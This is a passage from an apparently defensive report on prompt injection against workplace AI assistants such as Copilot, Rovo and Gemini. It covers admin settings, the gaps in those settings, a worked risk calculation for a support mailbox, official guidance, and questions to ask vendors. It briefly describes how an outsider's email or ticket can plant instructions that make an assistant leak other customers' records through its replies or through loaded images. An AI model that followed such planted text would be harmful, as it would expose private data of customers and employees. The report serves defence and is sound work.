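Microsoft's published defences for Copilot combine filters, closed exits and confirmation. Resistance through training comes with the model, which in Word is OpenAI's.

Google announced a similar mix for Gemini after the 2025 invitation study. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the model's general safety, also lists training, safeguards that run during use, and monitoring after release. Gemini's design already included some separation, but the model that made the decisions also read strangers' event titles. The dual LLM pattern is meant to prevent this.

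Several layers of defence work better than one. Chu argues that a control in one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another part, and in LLMail-Inject the combined defences stopped more teams than any single defence did. In the contest's second phase, which used improved defences, nobody beat the full set protecting GPT-4o-mini, though that phase was shorter and left out the two levels that involved a search. But layers that share a weakness can fail together. For example, a filter and a model may both accept a sentence because it sounds like office mail. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters. FIDES and CaMeL began as research, and the fixes Microsoft and Google have announced for attacks on their assistants mostly add to the narrower defences.

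### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into an input such as the name field of a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the typed values separately, so the database never treats a value as a command. David C writes that such attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, after a decade of break-ins pushed developers towards safer methods.

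Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, but David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it is dangerous to hope for a similar cure. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the distinction. A language model has no such built-in distinction, and marking text, filtering it or training the model only adds one on top. Companies should therefore expect some risk to remain, limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds, and avoid using a model where they can't tolerate that risk. David C also tells them to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

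Willison chose the name because both attacks come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. He agrees that no known method makes a model reliably keep the two apart, but he and others who favour separation by design argue that the model doesn't have to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe that a system can stay secure even if its model is vulnerable, provided ordinary software controls what the model's output can do.

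The two sides disagree less than they seem to. David C also recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model, and cites both the CaMeL and design-patterns papers. They still differ on how much such safeguards can cover. Parameterised queries sacrifice almost no functionality, because a database never needs to run a customer's name as a command. But people do ask assistants to act on the contents of an email, as in the banking tasks that FIDES refused. Separation can make prompt injection nearly as manageable as SQL injection when the assistant only has to store, summarise or pass on outside text. Somebody must still decide how far to trust text that has to influence what the assistant does next.

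## What can an organisation that uses these tools do now?

A company that subscribes to an AI assistant can decide who uses it, what it can read and what it can do without a person's approval, though the company can't redesign the assistant or fix its flaws. David C advises planning for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. For example, if the assistant can search the customer database and send email, the company should consider what an attacker could do with both.

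The vendors' settings help with this, but several cover less than an administrator might assume.

### Who has the assistant

By default, Microsoft lets all of an organisation's employees use Copilot's agents. An administrator can restrict them to certain groups or turn them off for everyone. But Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025) says that the company's own Researcher and Analyst agents stay available to everyone with a Copilot licence even then.

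Rovo is also available to everyone by default. Customers on the Enterprise plan can limit it to certain groups of users, as Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access for Enterprise* explains. Other customers can only block it app by app.

A company might block Rovo in Jira Service Management because strangers write the tickets there, but leave it on in Jira. Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access* says that Rovo's chat, AI search and "Create with Rovo" features remain available as long as any Jira app on the site has Rovo enabled. Atlassian also says that AI active in one app can use data from every app on the site. A stranger's ticket could therefore still reach Rovo when an engineer asks a question in Jira. To prevent this with these settings, the company would have to block Rovo in every app on the site.

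Connectors to other companies' products are easier to control. Atlassian leaves Rovo's connectors off until an administrator enables them, so a company can list the ones it has turned on and remove any that nobody uses.

### What outsiders can write into

Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a rule that stops Copilot from using emails sent from outside the company. The rule is part of data loss prevention (DLP), a set of controls on how software handles sensitive information. EchoLeak and all three ReLeak chains began with an outsider's email, so this rule would probably have stopped them however the attacker worded the email. It is off by default and still in preview, and Microsoft has postponed its general release from January to June 2027.

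Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the rule with a message from Google. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The rule also covers mail that arrived before an administrator turned it on, so employees may suddenly get different answers to the same question. Mail from a sister company counts as external if that company has its own Microsoft 365 environment.

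With the rule on, Ruth could not ask Copilot when her brake cables will arrive. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests using an administrative unit, a defined set of accounts, to apply the rule only to likely targets such as executives. Microsoft states that its Copilot policies don't support administrative units, but its page doesn't mention the email rule, so it may be out of date. An administrator can test whether the rule applies only to the unit by sending messages with an unusual subject from a private address to one account inside the unit and one outside it, then asking Copilot in each account to find the message.

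Blocking email leaves other routes open. Microsoft's DLP rules can't scan a file that an employee uploads with a request, and the rules based on confidentiality labels don't support calendar invitations. Google Workspace administrators can restrict which invitations appear in calendars automatically, but the "known senders" option still allows invitations from anyone the employee has dealt with before. In Slack, the organisation controls who has an account, and the attacker needed one for the 2024 attack on Slack AI.

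### How widely employees share files

Narrower file permissions reduce what an attacker can steal through any of these attacks, but reviewing years of shared folders is slow. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes a stopgap that hides a SharePoint site from Copilot and company-wide search without changing who can open its files. Until a change that Microsoft (2026) scheduled for late July, Copilot could still show employees files they had recently used on a hidden site.

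The stopgap doesn't work for OneDrive, and on a site with more than 500,000 items it may not take full effect for over a week. Copilot can still summarise a document that is open in Word. Microsoft warns that hiding too many sites makes Copilot's answers inaccurate or incomplete.

An organisation can also limit company-wide search and Copilot to an approved list of sites, as Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes. But employees can still use Copilot with files they own or have opened before, and for a finance director those may be the files an attacker wants most.

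A company can also stop Copilot from reading files and emails that have a certain label, such as "Highly Confidential". This protects only labelled items, and emails only if they were sent since the start of 2025. A separate rule checks the prompts employees type for card numbers and similar data. It would miss card numbers that planted instructions make Copilot retrieve from a file.

### Web switches and logs

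Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* lists two switches. "Web search" controls whether Rovo can search the web, and "Web access" controls whether it can open public web pages. Turning off only "Web search" may not prevent leaks, because PromptArmor found that Rovo could still send data to an outside address with that switch off.

"Web access" is the better switch to turn off because, according to its description, doing so should block the request used in the attack. PromptArmor doesn't report testing this switch, so a company should test it before relying on it. Atlassian warns that a connected tool may still work with web access disabled. The Hacker News recommends reviewing permissions and connectors instead of relying on the web-search switch alone.

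An organisation can turn off Copilot's web search with the policy "Allow web search in Copilot". Microsoft leaves web search on for most customers who don't set this policy. Turning it off stops Copilot from sending search queries to Bing, but it probably would not have stopped EchoLeak or SearchLeak, in which the data left when the employee's browser loaded an image. Microsoft's Researcher agent can also visit websites on a virtual computer, and administrators can limit it to a list of approved sites. In Slack, a company that runs its own agent can turn off previews for the links the agent posts.

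Copilot's audit log lists the files and other items that Copilot opened and shows whether Microsoft detected planted instructions in them. Microsoft's filter missed the ReLeak emails, so a negative entry is weak evidence that an item was safe, but a series of positive entries could reveal that someone is testing attacks. For agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, the audit log records only an identifier and omits the text of conversations. A separate Microsoft tool is designed to retrieve the text, but a company should check that this works before it has to investigate a suspected theft.

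### A 200-person company with a support mailbox

Suppose Ruth's bicycle company has 200 employees and a database of 20,000 customers. Its support team shares a mailbox that receives 300 messages a day, half of which require looking up a customer's record. The team's assistant can search the mailbox and the database and send replies.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who can write into the assistant's context? | Anyone who emails support, anyone whose words end up in a customer record, and the author of any file an employee uploads |
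| What can the assistant read? | Every message in the mailbox, all 20,000 records, and any files the employee may open |
| Where can its output go? | Replies to customers, and images or links in its answers |

Data leaks are hardest to prevent in replies, because the assistant may be replying to the attacker. An attacker could send an email about a late delivery with instructions for the assistant to include other customers' addresses in its reply. Cato's attack through Atlassian support tickets worked this way.

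The company could remove a connector, narrow permissions or require approval. The times in the table are based on the assumption that looking up a customer by hand takes one minute and checking a reply takes 20 seconds.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open | Work it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the customer database | Theft of customer records through the assistant | Theft of other customers' emails from the mailbox | 150 lookups a day, or two and a half hours |
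| Let the assistant open only the sender's record and the support team's files | Theft of records in bulk | Theft of that one record, the team's files or old emails | Initial setup, then manual lookups for people who write from a new address |
| Require approval for every reply | Leaks in replies, if the employee notices them | Leaks through images in the assistant's answers | 300 checks a day, or an hour and 40 minutes |

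Disconnecting the database still leaves all three parts of the lethal trifecta in place if the assistant can use the mailbox. The mailbox holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and the assistant can reply to them.

The company should probably narrow the assistant's permissions first. An attacker could then get at most one record instead of 20,000, and the team would lose little time. Limiting the assistant's searches to the sender's own messages would also protect most of the old emails. Ordinary software has to enforce both limits, because planted text could override an instruction to the model.

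Approval is a useful second step and adds less work than the table suggests, since the team should read the replies anyway to catch ordinary mistakes. But reviewers will read the 300th reply less carefully than the first. Software could help by holding back any reply that contains another customer's email address or order number, so the team knows which ones need a closer look.

### What official guidance advises

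The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Organisations should give agents little access at first, expand it gradually and restrict them to approved tools. A person should approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as sending data out of the network or deleting important records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value.

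Taken literally, the first rule would forbid the bicycle company's assistant, because customer records are sensitive. Such a ban goes further than the evidence of actual harm supports. The agencies illustrate the risks with hypothetical scenarios, and no publicly confirmed case exists of someone stealing from a named company by hijacking its workplace assistant. Their caution is still reasonable, since a company might not notice such a theft.

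The agencies are also more confident in some of their technical advice than the tests justify. They recommend a clear hierarchy of instructions in the prompt to "ensure" that agents follow the intended priorities, but adaptive attacks have defeated similar ways of marking and ordering text. The agencies are more careful about filters and other checks on input, which they say can "partially mitigate" many risks. Other advice is for developers; a Copilot customer, for example, can't give each of Microsoft's agents its own cryptographic keys.

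The agencies also point readers to publications from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its AI Risk Management Framework and its guidance on "zero trust". Under zero trust, systems check each request for access instead of trusting everything inside the company's network. This helps if a criminal steals a password or breaks into one computer. It helps less against planted instructions, because the request comes from the real account of an employee who has permission to make it.

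OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, puts prompt injection first on its list of risks for applications built on language models. The ranking helps developers set priorities but doesn't show how often such attacks succeed against real companies. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that OWASP's 2025 list may miss some attacks specific to agents, and refer readers to OWASP's separate 2026 list for those systems.

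### Accepting some risk or switching features off

The case for accepting some risk is that the benefits are visible every day, while confirmed losses are hard to find. Restrictions also do harm, since an assistant that can't see the relevant email may give a wrong answer. Employees who lose the approved assistant may paste the same data into one the company doesn't oversee.

The case for switching features off is that using them means trusting vendor promises the company can't check. Microsoft stated in its documentation that Copilot's code interpreter was isolated from the network, but Cato showed that it wasn't. Some flaws also stay open for months after someone reports them. One stolen acquisition plan could cost the company more than the assistant saves it over several years.

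A rough calculation can help an organisation decide whether to use a particular connector. The database connector in the example saves two and a half hours a day, which is worth €25,000 a year at €40 an hour and 250 working days. If a leak of all 20,000 records would cost €1 million, the connector is worth having only if the chance of one is below 2.5% a year. Nobody can estimate that chance with much confidence. But if narrower permissions reduced the loss to €10,000, the connector would probably pay for itself even with one leak every year.

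This is a good reason to limit the damage an attack could do before debating how likely one is. A company can turn off unused features with almost no disruption. It also makes sense to deny the assistant access to a few collections of very sensitive files, such as acquisition plans, even if that makes some answers worse. For routine work with limited data, accepting the remaining risk seems reasonable.

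### Questions to put to a vendor

A buyer has the most influence before signing. It should ask for written answers, so that it can hold the vendor to them later.

| Question | What to look for in the answer |
|---|---|
| Which text from outsiders can reach the assistant without an employee choosing it? | A full list, including invitations, forms and tickets, with a way to exclude each |
| Does the assistant act with the employee's permissions or its own? | A way to narrow them for each task |
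| Which features can contact an outside server? | Images, link previews and background processing of files, as well as web search |
| If we turn off web search, can the assistant still open an address it wrote itself? | A plain yes or no, and a test the customer can repeat |
| Which actions run without approval by default? | Confirmation that the software waits for an answer before it saves, sends or loads anything |
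| What do the logs record, and for how long? | The documents retrieved, the tools used and the text of the answer, kept for longer than the vendor usually takes to fix a flaw |
| Who has tried to break the defences? | Results from outside testers who revised their attacks, including the number of attempts |
| Will you tell us about flaws you have already fixed? | A notice with dates, even if customers don't need to install anything |
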